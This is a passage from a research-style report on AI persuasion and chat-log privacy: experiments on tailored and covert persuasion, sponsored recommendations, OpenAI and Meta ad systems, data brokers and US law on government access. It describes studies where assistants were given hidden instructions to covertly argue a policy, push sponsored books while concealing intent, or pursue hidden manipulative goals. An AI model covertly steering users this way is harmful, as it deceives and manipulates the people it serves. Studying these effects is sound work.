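These results conflict less than they seem to. The experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues were too small to detect the 0.43-point gain found in the larger study, so they don't contradict it. The advertising studies that found a benefit measured what people bought or said they would spend, which may be easier to change than a political opinion.

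The result from Salvi and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It may be partly luck, since small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The format may also matter, because the researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, which could have made it more useful to know which argument to choose. A model that can write at length can give a person several arguments, so it doesn't need to guess which one will work.

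Length of contact alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the two conversation studies got very different results. All of these experiments were short, and none tested what happens when an assistant has months to learn what works on one person.

### What a chat log might add

None of the experiments described here used a person's real conversations with an assistant as the profile. Simpler kinds of tailoring have also had few tests, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes only one study that explicitly tailored the messages.

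Logs would probably be a poor basis for tailoring to personality. If the benefit of a match is proportional to how strongly someone has a trait, the gain shrinks along with the correlation between the profile and the trait. In the Rome study, the old personality scores correlated at 0.88 with new ones. The chatbot that secretly assessed people in the experiment by Peters and colleagues reached 0.44, which is half as much, so ads based on its estimates should add about half of the $117, or $58. With estimates from chats with the plain assistant, which correlated at 0.12, the gain would be

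$117 × 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ $16

But chat logs contain a lot of information that personality scores and demographics leave out, such as people's reasons for their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models a little of this kind of information, and the gain was still below one point. A longer record might increase the gain, for example by showing which arguments a person had accepted before.

A log could be more useful for deciding whom to contact, about what and when, than for tailoring the message. In all the experiments with language models, the researchers chose the topic or product in advance, so tailoring could change only how the message made its case. The clinic in Ines's case used her profile mainly to find someone who seemed to need its treatment. An ad for home care would interest her this month even if it were badly written, but it would not have interested her a year ago.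 The experiments don't measure the advantage of choosing the right person, topic and time, so they can't show that a log is useless to an advertiser.

### Half a point across ten million people

If a political party has an assistant discuss a policy with ten million voters, and tailoring adds half a percentage point to the effect, average agreement with the policy rises by an extra half point on a scale from 0 to 100. That could happen if all ten million people moved half a point, if only 500,000 moved ten points, or if only 50,000 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement, so it doesn't necessarily mean that half a percent of voters changed their minds.

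If everyone moves by the same small amount, the number who cross from disagreement to agreement depends on how many were already close to the middle:

people who cross ≈ number of people × shift × share of people per point near the middle

If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, 1% of people are at each point, and 10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 50,000 people cross the middle. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the middle with a standard deviation of 20, about 2% of people are at each point near the middle, and about 100,000 cross. If most people are firmly for or against the policy, far fewer cross. Many of those who cross would still vote as before because they care more about other issues. The rest could matter in a very close election. But the party would first have to persuade ten million people to spend about nine minutes each discussing politics with an AI, and most of the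 shift in opinion would come from the conversation itself.

Half a point is very little for any one of these voters. Someone whose agreement would have been 62 ends up at 62.5. People's answers to the same question vary by more than that from week to week, so nobody could identify which voters crossed the midpoint because of the tailoring.

Tailoring may also affect some people much more than the average. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages worked better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people, but found no such differences by gender, education, party or religion. The average gain would also be half a point if tailoring moved one person in twenty by ten points and had no effect on the rest. If those people were mostly ill, lonely or frightened, tailoring would be much more dangerous than the average suggests.

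## How far can an assistant move someone who talks with it regularly?

An assistant that argues openly for a policy can change people's opinions a lot in 15 minutes, though most of the effect fades within months. When researchers had an assistant slip arguments into people's everyday chats for eight weeks, opinions hardly changed. Steering people from one product to another is much easier, at least when little is at stake.

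The company that holds a user's logs usually also runs the assistant, so it can try to influence the user by changing the assistant's instructions. Tailoring a political conversation to the user adds little to its effect, so the effect it would have without tailoring matters more.

### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

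| Persuader | Movement in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13 to 14 points |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

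The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

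The AI was also better at raising money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The donations were real, but it is easier to give away part of a bonus than money one already had.

The effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. An assistant that people use every day could in principle renew the effect before it fades, but only if users keep returning to the subject.

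### Getting people to act

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had 14,779 British adults talk with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to get each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website and signed with a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

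Changes in attitude did not predict these actions. The researchers found almost no correlation between how much a version of the conversation changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced (0.05 across 15 versions in one study and 0.18 across eight in the other). Both correlations are very uncertain. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

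Other results are better evidence that changing people's attitudes and getting them to act are different tasks. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined several techniques. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it.

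A chat log could therefore help a campaign even if it doesn't make arguments more convincing, because it can show who already agrees but hasn't acted. If Ines opposes a strike but is likely to miss the ballot, the campaign against the strike would gain more from reminding her of the date than from arguing with her.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. The researchers built an assistant with features like ChatGPT's, which 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly divided the voters into three groups. One group's assistant began to argue covertly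 against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. They gave the assistant a hidden instruction to watch for such openings, explain the idea, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The assistant could do this at most once in a conversation and had to leave the topic out if no opening arose. A second model checked whether each addition sounded natural. If an added paragraph at the end of a reply seemed forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it.

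The assistant rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave everyone in the study a daily economics story and suggested conversation topics, which raised that share to 60% by the end. Most other political subjects would have offered even fewer openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

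| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The points in the last row are based on how many people switched between supporting the payment and not supporting it, so they aren't comparable with average movement on a scale from 0 to 100. With the margin of error, the covert group's result ranges from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

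The rarity of openings explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is also much weaker than a discussion. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, while the assistant in the open one wrote about 212 words on it. People whose habits gave the assistant many openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but their opinions moved no further.

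The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the time they measured its effect. In an earlier test on the same platform, a conversation that praised social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded as much, it would have been about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

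Some users noticed. The covert group rated their assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade than people with the ordinary assistant rated theirs, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could lose customers this way, but the evidence is weak. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although the researchers were paying them to use it.

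The experiment makes it unlikely that one restrained, hidden instruction could swing support for a policy like this by more than about four points in two months. It doesn't rule out a shift of one or two points, which could matter in a close vote.

### Could a real company do more?

A more determined company could train a model to be persuasive instead of just instructing it to be. It could also rely on slanted sources or tilt every answer about politics instead of raising one policy now and then. The participants had used the assistant for only a month before the covert phase began, and they had agreed to a study in which they might see persuasive information. People who have relied on an assistant for years may be less guarded.

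The experiment also had the assistant argue against every user's existing view. A company that wanted a policy to pass could instead encourage people who already support it to vote, which the petition study suggests is easier than changing opinions.

The covert effect was no larger among undecided users, those whose views were near the middle of the scale. But only 99 of the 1,422 people in the covert group started out neutral, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

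Other parts of the study's design probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and added features that created openings for persuasion. People have firmer opinions about well-known candidates and hear many other arguments about them.

People also seldom ask assistants about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, of 250,000 American conversations from late September 2026. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote. But someone who asks an assistant how to vote has already raised the subject, whereas the covert version had to wait for an opening. We can learn little from the experiment about how far a biased answer could move that person.

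### Recommendations inside answers

People who ask an assistant what to buy also give it a chance to influence them. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot could significantly shift people's choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive from a real catalog. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so a reader unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

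| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

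The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, so people's choices changed mostly because of what the chatbot said. The warning and labels reduced the effect only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, but readers still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would by chance, and fewer than 15% of them noticed any bias.

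These effects are far larger than the political ones, but the readers had little reason to resist. The book was free, and the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others because the researchers had picked them at random. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, most people in every group took the dollar. A chatbot that can influence which of two novels someone picks may not be able to sell them an expensive medical treatment.

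Assistants may also recommend products that are worse for the user. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test of 23 models whose instructions gently favored a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight. The test did not measure whether travelers would have paid the higher price.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) compared people's everyday chats with their browsing. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2% searched for it in the week after an assistant recommended it, compared with 2.9% in similar earlier weeks. Visits to a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Searches for competing brands that the same answers didn't mention rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so a general interest in shopping can't explain most of the increase. Some users may still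 have had the recommended brand in mind before they asked. The effect was much smaller than in the book experiment, partly because everyone in that experiment had to choose something.

Results from one topic may not apply to another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Among 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, the model changed both beliefs and behavior, but the results differed by topic and country. The model was not consistently more successful when it used more manipulative tactics.

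### Five days of personal advice

Regular use might influence people more through the relationship it builds than through any single argument. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, like an assistant with memory. Another received a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand, and a third had no personal information.

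In all three groups, people felt closer to the AI as the days passed, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness grew just as fast without personal information as with it. The researchers attribute most of the changes to repeated contact. That is plausible, but every participant talked to an AI, so we can't be sure how much of the change came from the conversations and how much from getting used to the study.

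People did seem to disclose more personal information to the version with memory. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster than in the group without personalization, although the difference in the five-day average just missed statistical significance. Participants didn't report disclosing more, so someone deciding whether to turn memory on may not notice how it affects what they reveal.

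On the first day, people were less willing to follow advice from the two personalized versions. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions about how to personalize may have put people off. By the end of the study, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal information were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose AI had seen their questionnaire didn't become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The researchers suggest that an AI that draws on a questionnaire feels more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this.

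### A loop of trust and disclosure

These findings suggest a possible feedback loop. Regular contact makes people trust an assistant, so they tell it more. The company can then build a better profile of them and use it to influence them. If the advice feels more personal, they may come back more often. Researchers have tested several of these links separately.

People don't seem to trust an accurate assistant more than an inaccurate one unless they find out whether its answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people answered hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if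 it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. Much everyday advice comes without feedback. If an assistant recommends a home-care agency for Ines's father, she will never learn how a different agency would have treated him.

It is less certain that trust leads people to disclose more. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, a chatbot that responded with empathy and shared other people's stories got more personal information from users than an ordinary one did, and users trusted it just as much. But the researchers varied the chatbot's behavior, not how much people trusted it, so the result doesn't show that trust itself leads to disclosure.

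More disclosure improves some predictions, although a longer history often adds little. Whether a better profile gives more influence seems to depend on the decision. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preselected ranking, and rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't, though the evidence and recommendation were the same. People felt more influenced by the personal framing but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct.

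That is a much bigger effect than the half point that tailoring added in politics. The stocks were about equally attractive by design, so people had little reason to stick to their original order. Deciding between two similar savings accounts or care agencies may be more like choosing among these stocks than like changing one's mind about immigration.

There is little evidence that successful influence brings people back. The covert arguments about basic income made users slightly less willing to keep using the assistant, but a company that gave people advice they liked might get the opposite result. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides conversations in which 770 Italians each discussed one topic with the same model once a week for four weeks, which could show whether persuasion grows or fades with repetition. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole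 loop, which would require following people for much longer while an assistant used what they disclosed to influence them.

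## What do companies do with what people tell their assistants?

OpenAI and Meta use people's conversations with their assistants to choose which ads to show them. OpenAI says it never shows the conversations to advertisers and doesn't let ads affect ChatGPT's answers. Nobody has shown otherwise, but outsiders have no good way to check. Some employers can read the chats on accounts they provide, and at least one data broker has obtained chats through browser extensions. There seem to be no documented cases of an insurer, lender or shop using chat logs to refuse someone or set a price.

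### What the companies keep

The table shows the default rules for personal accounts in the companies' own policies as of late 2025, except for OpenAI's ads, which came later. The companies revise these policies often.

| Company (assistant) | How long it keeps chats | Trains models on them | Uses them to choose ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, since February 2026 |
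| Google (Gemini) | 18 months, or up to three years if a reviewer has read them | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No fixed limit | Yes | Yes, since December 2025 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 18 months | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows personalized ads |
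| xAI (Grok) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Elon Musk had announced plans for ads in Grok's answers |

All six assistants had some form of memory by then. All six companies also let staff or contractors read some conversations, for example to investigate abuse or improve a model. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes a program, Project Lily, in which contractors read real users' ChatGPT messages.

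In a DuckDuckGo survey, 53% of people didn't know or weren't sure whether AI tools train on what they type, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026). One in three AI users said they had told a chatbot a secret they had kept from people they trust. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has a reason to publicize such numbers, but they are believable.

Whether a company keeps chats matters more here than whether it trains on them. Ines's stored conversations and her assistant's memory amount to a file on her that an insurer could ask for. A model trained on millions of chats may occasionally repeat a passage from one of them, but it doesn't contain such a file.

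### Meta's ads

Meta began using conversations with Meta AI to personalize posts and ads on December 16, 2025. It left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to The Star's *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025), probably because of their privacy laws. Meta AI had a billion monthly users at the time. The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* reported that the change covers typed and spoken conversations, and that users outside the excluded regions can't opt out.

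Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health, political views and ethnic origin. That still leaves many conversations it could use. If Ines asked Meta AI about Parkinson's disease, the rule should stop Meta from using that question to choose her ads. The rule might not cover questions about bathroom grab rails and how to take unpaid leave, but someone who saw both could guess that she was looking after a relative.

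The new rules also cover people who have never used the assistant. Facebook's revised privacy policy lets it collect what other people tell Meta AI about a user, including messages they share with it (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). If Ines's father has a Facebook account, Meta may therefore collect what she tells Meta AI about him.

### Ads in ChatGPT

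OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The program has grown quickly since then.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Ads begin in the United States |
| April 21 | Advertisers can pay per click |
| May 5 | Any US business can buy ads, with no minimum spend |
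| May 14 | Advertisers can upload lists of people to target or avoid |
| August 11 | Ads launch in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| August 31 | Sales open to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa |
| October 5 | Picture ads appear while ChatGPT generates an image |

OpenAI at first required advertisers to spend at least $200,000 on ChatGPT ads, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self-serve expands* (2026). By the end of August, it had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its own *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The holiday rush probably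 inflates the last figure, which still comes to only $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Meta earned about $50 per daily user in 2024, nearly all of it from ads. The two figures use different user counts, but OpenAI clearly has room to earn more.

### How an ad finds a conversation

OpenAI matches ads to conversations, so an advertiser can reach people discussing a subject without seeing what they wrote. The advertiser writes an ad, states the most it will pay, and adds "context hints", which describe the conversations where the ad might be relevant. Cox tested this by buying two ads that warned users their chats weren't private, and used a hint to request people who were discussing privacy or AI.

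*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that when a user writes to ChatGPT, a separate language model reads the conversation, including earlier messages, to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's system then writes its own search queries and looks for ads that fit them. Advertisers can't see these queries, and OpenAI isn't planning to give them reports on individual prompts, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026).

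If several ads fit, OpenAI holds what its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual version of such an auction, the ad with the highest product of bid and relevance wins, and its owner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a home-care agency bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a furniture shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The agency wins by 2.4 to 2.0, and pays

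$5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = $2.50

People are more likely to click on an ad that suits the conversation, so OpenAI earns more from such ads. This gives the company a reason to use as much information about the user as it can.

By default, OpenAI can choose which ads to show in ChatGPT using the current conversation and a few other facts, such as the user's general location, language and device. If the user accepts personalized ads, it can also use past chats, memory and the ads the user has clicked or hidden, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users can turn personalization off. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

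OpenAI doesn't accept political ads and doesn't place any ads beside conversations about sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics. The second rule governs where ads appear, but OpenAI doesn't specify on the page that sets out these rules whether a chat about an illness can influence which ad appears a week later beside a chat about holidays.

It also tries not to show ads to anyone under 18. To find minors who haven't given their age, it predicts users' ages from signals such as when they use ChatGPT and what they talk about.

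### What a click gives away

OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views, clicks and sales. But an advertiser can put a tag in an ad's link that shows which ad brought a visitor to its website. If that ad was meant for a certain kind of conversation, the advertiser has a clue about what the visitor was discussing. Once the visitor enters a name or an email address, the advertiser can add the clue to that person's file.

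Suppose 5% of a lender's applicants are behind on their bills, and those applicants are ten times as likely as the others to have come through an ad aimed at conversations about overdue bills. For someone who came through that ad,

odds of being behind = (5/95) × 10 = 10/19

which is a probability of about 34%. The lender has learned a lot from one click, although about two thirds of these applicants are not behind on anything. The clue would often be weaker in practice, because OpenAI treats the hints only as guidance and may show the ad in other conversations. There is no public evidence that a lender has done this.

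Advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, they can then show a campaign only to people on the list, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. Advertisers can't see who matched, and a list must match at least 25,000 users before they can target it.

The same minimum applies to the number of people left when an advertiser targets one list and excludes another. Otherwise, someone could target a list of 25,000 people that included Ines, exclude everyone else on it, and know that any click came from her. A newer version of the same instructions allows smaller lists for exclusions. Advertisers can also narrow many campaigns to a city or postal code, according to OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads*. OpenAI mentions no minimum number of people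 after that step, so the group that sees an ad may be much smaller than 25,000.

### What advertisers send back

OpenAI also receives information from advertisers, who install its code on their websites to measure how many people buy something after seeing an ad. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, examined the traffic from 936 of these installations. The code can send OpenAI the page's address and an identifier linked to the visitor's ChatGPT account. On Buchodi's phone, 12 commercial websites sent the same identifier.

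Some of the page addresses in the wider traffic were revealing, such as those naming a medical condition, a service for people in debt and a form for people considering a lawsuit. The code also collected email addresses and phone numbers from advertisers' pages and scrambled them before sending them. OpenAI could still match them to accounts, because scrambling the same address or number always gives the same result.

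OpenAI classifies the identifier as an analytics cookie, so, according to Buchodi, someone who accepts analytics cookies but refuses marketing ones still gets it. Buchodi asked OpenAI about this and received a reply that didn't answer the question.

Buchodi observed the mechanism in Chrome on Android phones, and it doesn't work on iPhones. Only about one ChatGPT session in five set it up. The traffic doesn't show what OpenAI does with the information it receives, but OpenAI wrote in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* that stronger signals from such measurement help it show more relevant ads. A user who never mentions an illness to ChatGPT may still reveal it to OpenAI by reading about it on an advertiser's website.

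### Do the walls hold?

OpenAI argues that ads pay for a free service that would otherwise be slower or more limited. This is a serious argument, since the models are expensive to run and many users couldn't afford a subscription. People who dislike ads can pay for a higher plan, or keep the free one without ads but with fewer messages and without features such as image generation. OpenAI also says that ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, that ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it, and that it doesn't try to maximize the time people spend there. It has a commercial reason to keep these promises, because users might leave if they caught it selling its answers.

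Critics think competition will weaken the promises. Battelle (2026), in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale*, points out that advertisers who pay per click can compare ChatGPT directly with Google, Meta and Amazon. If ChatGPT's ads do worse, he argues, OpenAI will have to change its products until the ads do better. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, doubts that advertisers will settle for a labeled ad box when people come for the assistant's personal answers.

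In the experiment with free books, what the chatbot said mattered far more than which books it showed first. If that held for ordinary products, an advertiser should be willing to pay far more to influence what ChatGPT writes than to appear underneath it, which would make a place in the answer tempting to sell.

So far, the critics seem to be right about data, but their claims about answers are unproven. In its first eight months, the ad program added customer lists and tracking on other websites. OpenAI promised in February to prevent narrow targeting, and the 25,000-person minimum partly does this. There is no published evidence that an advertiser has seen a user's conversation through the ad system, or that payments have changed an answer.

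There is also little evidence that answers have stayed independent of ads. OpenAI reported in March that ads hadn't affected its measures of users' trust. But most readers in the book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was promoting certain books, so people might go on trusting a biased assistant. The NYU center notes that users can't inspect how OpenAI trains its models, so they can't tell whether it has trained them to slightly favor a product. A researcher could compare answers to the same questions from accounts with and without ads, but this wouldn't detect a change that OpenAI had made for everyone.

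### Employers

An employer that provides an assistant may be able to read what its workers write to it. Business versions of ChatGPT and Claude can give administrators access to chats and files, depending on the service and account, according to Tech Times UK. Employers have ordinary reasons to want this access, such as investigating a leak of customer data.

A worker has more to fear from an employer reading their chats than from an advertiser, though, because the employer decides who is promoted or dismissed. If Ines used her work account to ask about the strike ballot or about leave to care for her father, her manager might learn of her plans before she had decided anything. Employers' access to such chats is well documented, but how often they use it to discipline or pass over workers is unknown. A worker who missed a promotion because of a chat would probably never learn the reason.

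### Data brokers

Chats can also leak from the user's own browser. Koi, a security company, reported in December 2025 that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that promised privacy, had been copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants since July. It copied both messages and replies, even when its privacy service was off. Its privacy policy disclosed that it shared data with an affiliated data broker, which sold insights drawn from people's browsing. Related extensions contained the same code, and together they had more than eight million users.

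The extension read the conversations as they passed through the browser, so no assistant company had to sell or lose any data. A strict policy at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented it. Most users probably didn't know, since the new code arrived in an automatic update.

Some people agree to this collection, as the shoppers Iannelli and Ai studied did. Companies that want to know which products assistants recommend evidently buy this material, and they can learn that from totals without building a profile of anyone.

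### Insurers, lenders and prices

No insurer is publicly known to have refused someone because of a chat log, and no lender or shop is publicly known to have set a price from one, though these are the uses people fear most. Companies may not need chat logs for these decisions, since an insurer can ask applicants about their health and a lender can buy a credit report.

The fear is still reasonable, because insurers have used other data in this way. General Motors collected records of how its customers drove and sold them to data brokers, whose reports some insurers used to set premiums. Many drivers learned of this only after their premiums had gone up. Chats would be harder to use than records of hard braking, since a program would have to work out whose symptoms a user was describing. But in some countries, an insurer that refused Ines because of a chat would not have to tell her that was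 the reason, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems that insurers don't use chats.

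## How do governments obtain chat logs and profiles, and what have they done with them?

Governments mostly get chat logs when they order an AI company to hand them over, when they search someone's phone, or when the company reports a user to the police. Very few users have been affected so far, but the number is rising quickly. No government is publicly known to have used predictions from chat logs to control people. The closest case is in Xinjiang, a region in western China, where police used other kinds of data to choose thousands of people to detain.

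### The routes to a log

| Route | What it takes in the United States | When the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant served on the company | A judge who finds probable cause | Before disclosure, unless a gag order forbids it |
| Subpoena served on the company | Often no judge, but it yields account details, not chats | Before disclosure, unless a gag order forbids it |
| Emergency request | A company that agrees someone is in danger | Often afterwards |
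| Report by the company | The company's own decision | Perhaps when the police arrive |
| Search of a phone or computer | A warrant or the owner's consent | Usually at the time |
| Lawsuit | A demand for relevant evidence | During the case |
| Purchase | A seller | Probably never |

The first three rows reflect OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests. Police who don't have a warrant yet can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, so a suspect can't rely on deleting chats in the meantime. An official making an emergency request must explain the danger and why there is no time to get a warrant. Anthropic has similar rules. Some kinds of encryption would stop a company from reading users' chats, so it could not hand over readable chats under a warrant, in an emergency or in a report of its own. Police could still find chats on a phone, and a court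 could order the user to produce them.

### What American law protects

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what email and storage companies may disclose. It bars them from giving message contents to the parties in a civil lawsuit but lets them warn the police in an emergency. In December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

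Other judges may disagree with Corley, who was deciding only whether to keep some court documents secret and required OpenAI to justify the secrecy. If they agree, the Act would not stop a company from giving chats to any official who simply asked for them. OpenAI's demand for a warrant would then rest on its own policy and the Constitution.

The Constitution's Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy in records they have given to someone else, such as a bank or a phone company. Under this third-party doctrine, Ines's log might have no constitutional protection, because she gave it to the company that runs her assistant.

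The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. It went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which makes a company search its records for phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. The Court held that this was a search even though police obtained only two hours of Okello Chatrie's location data from Google, according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026).

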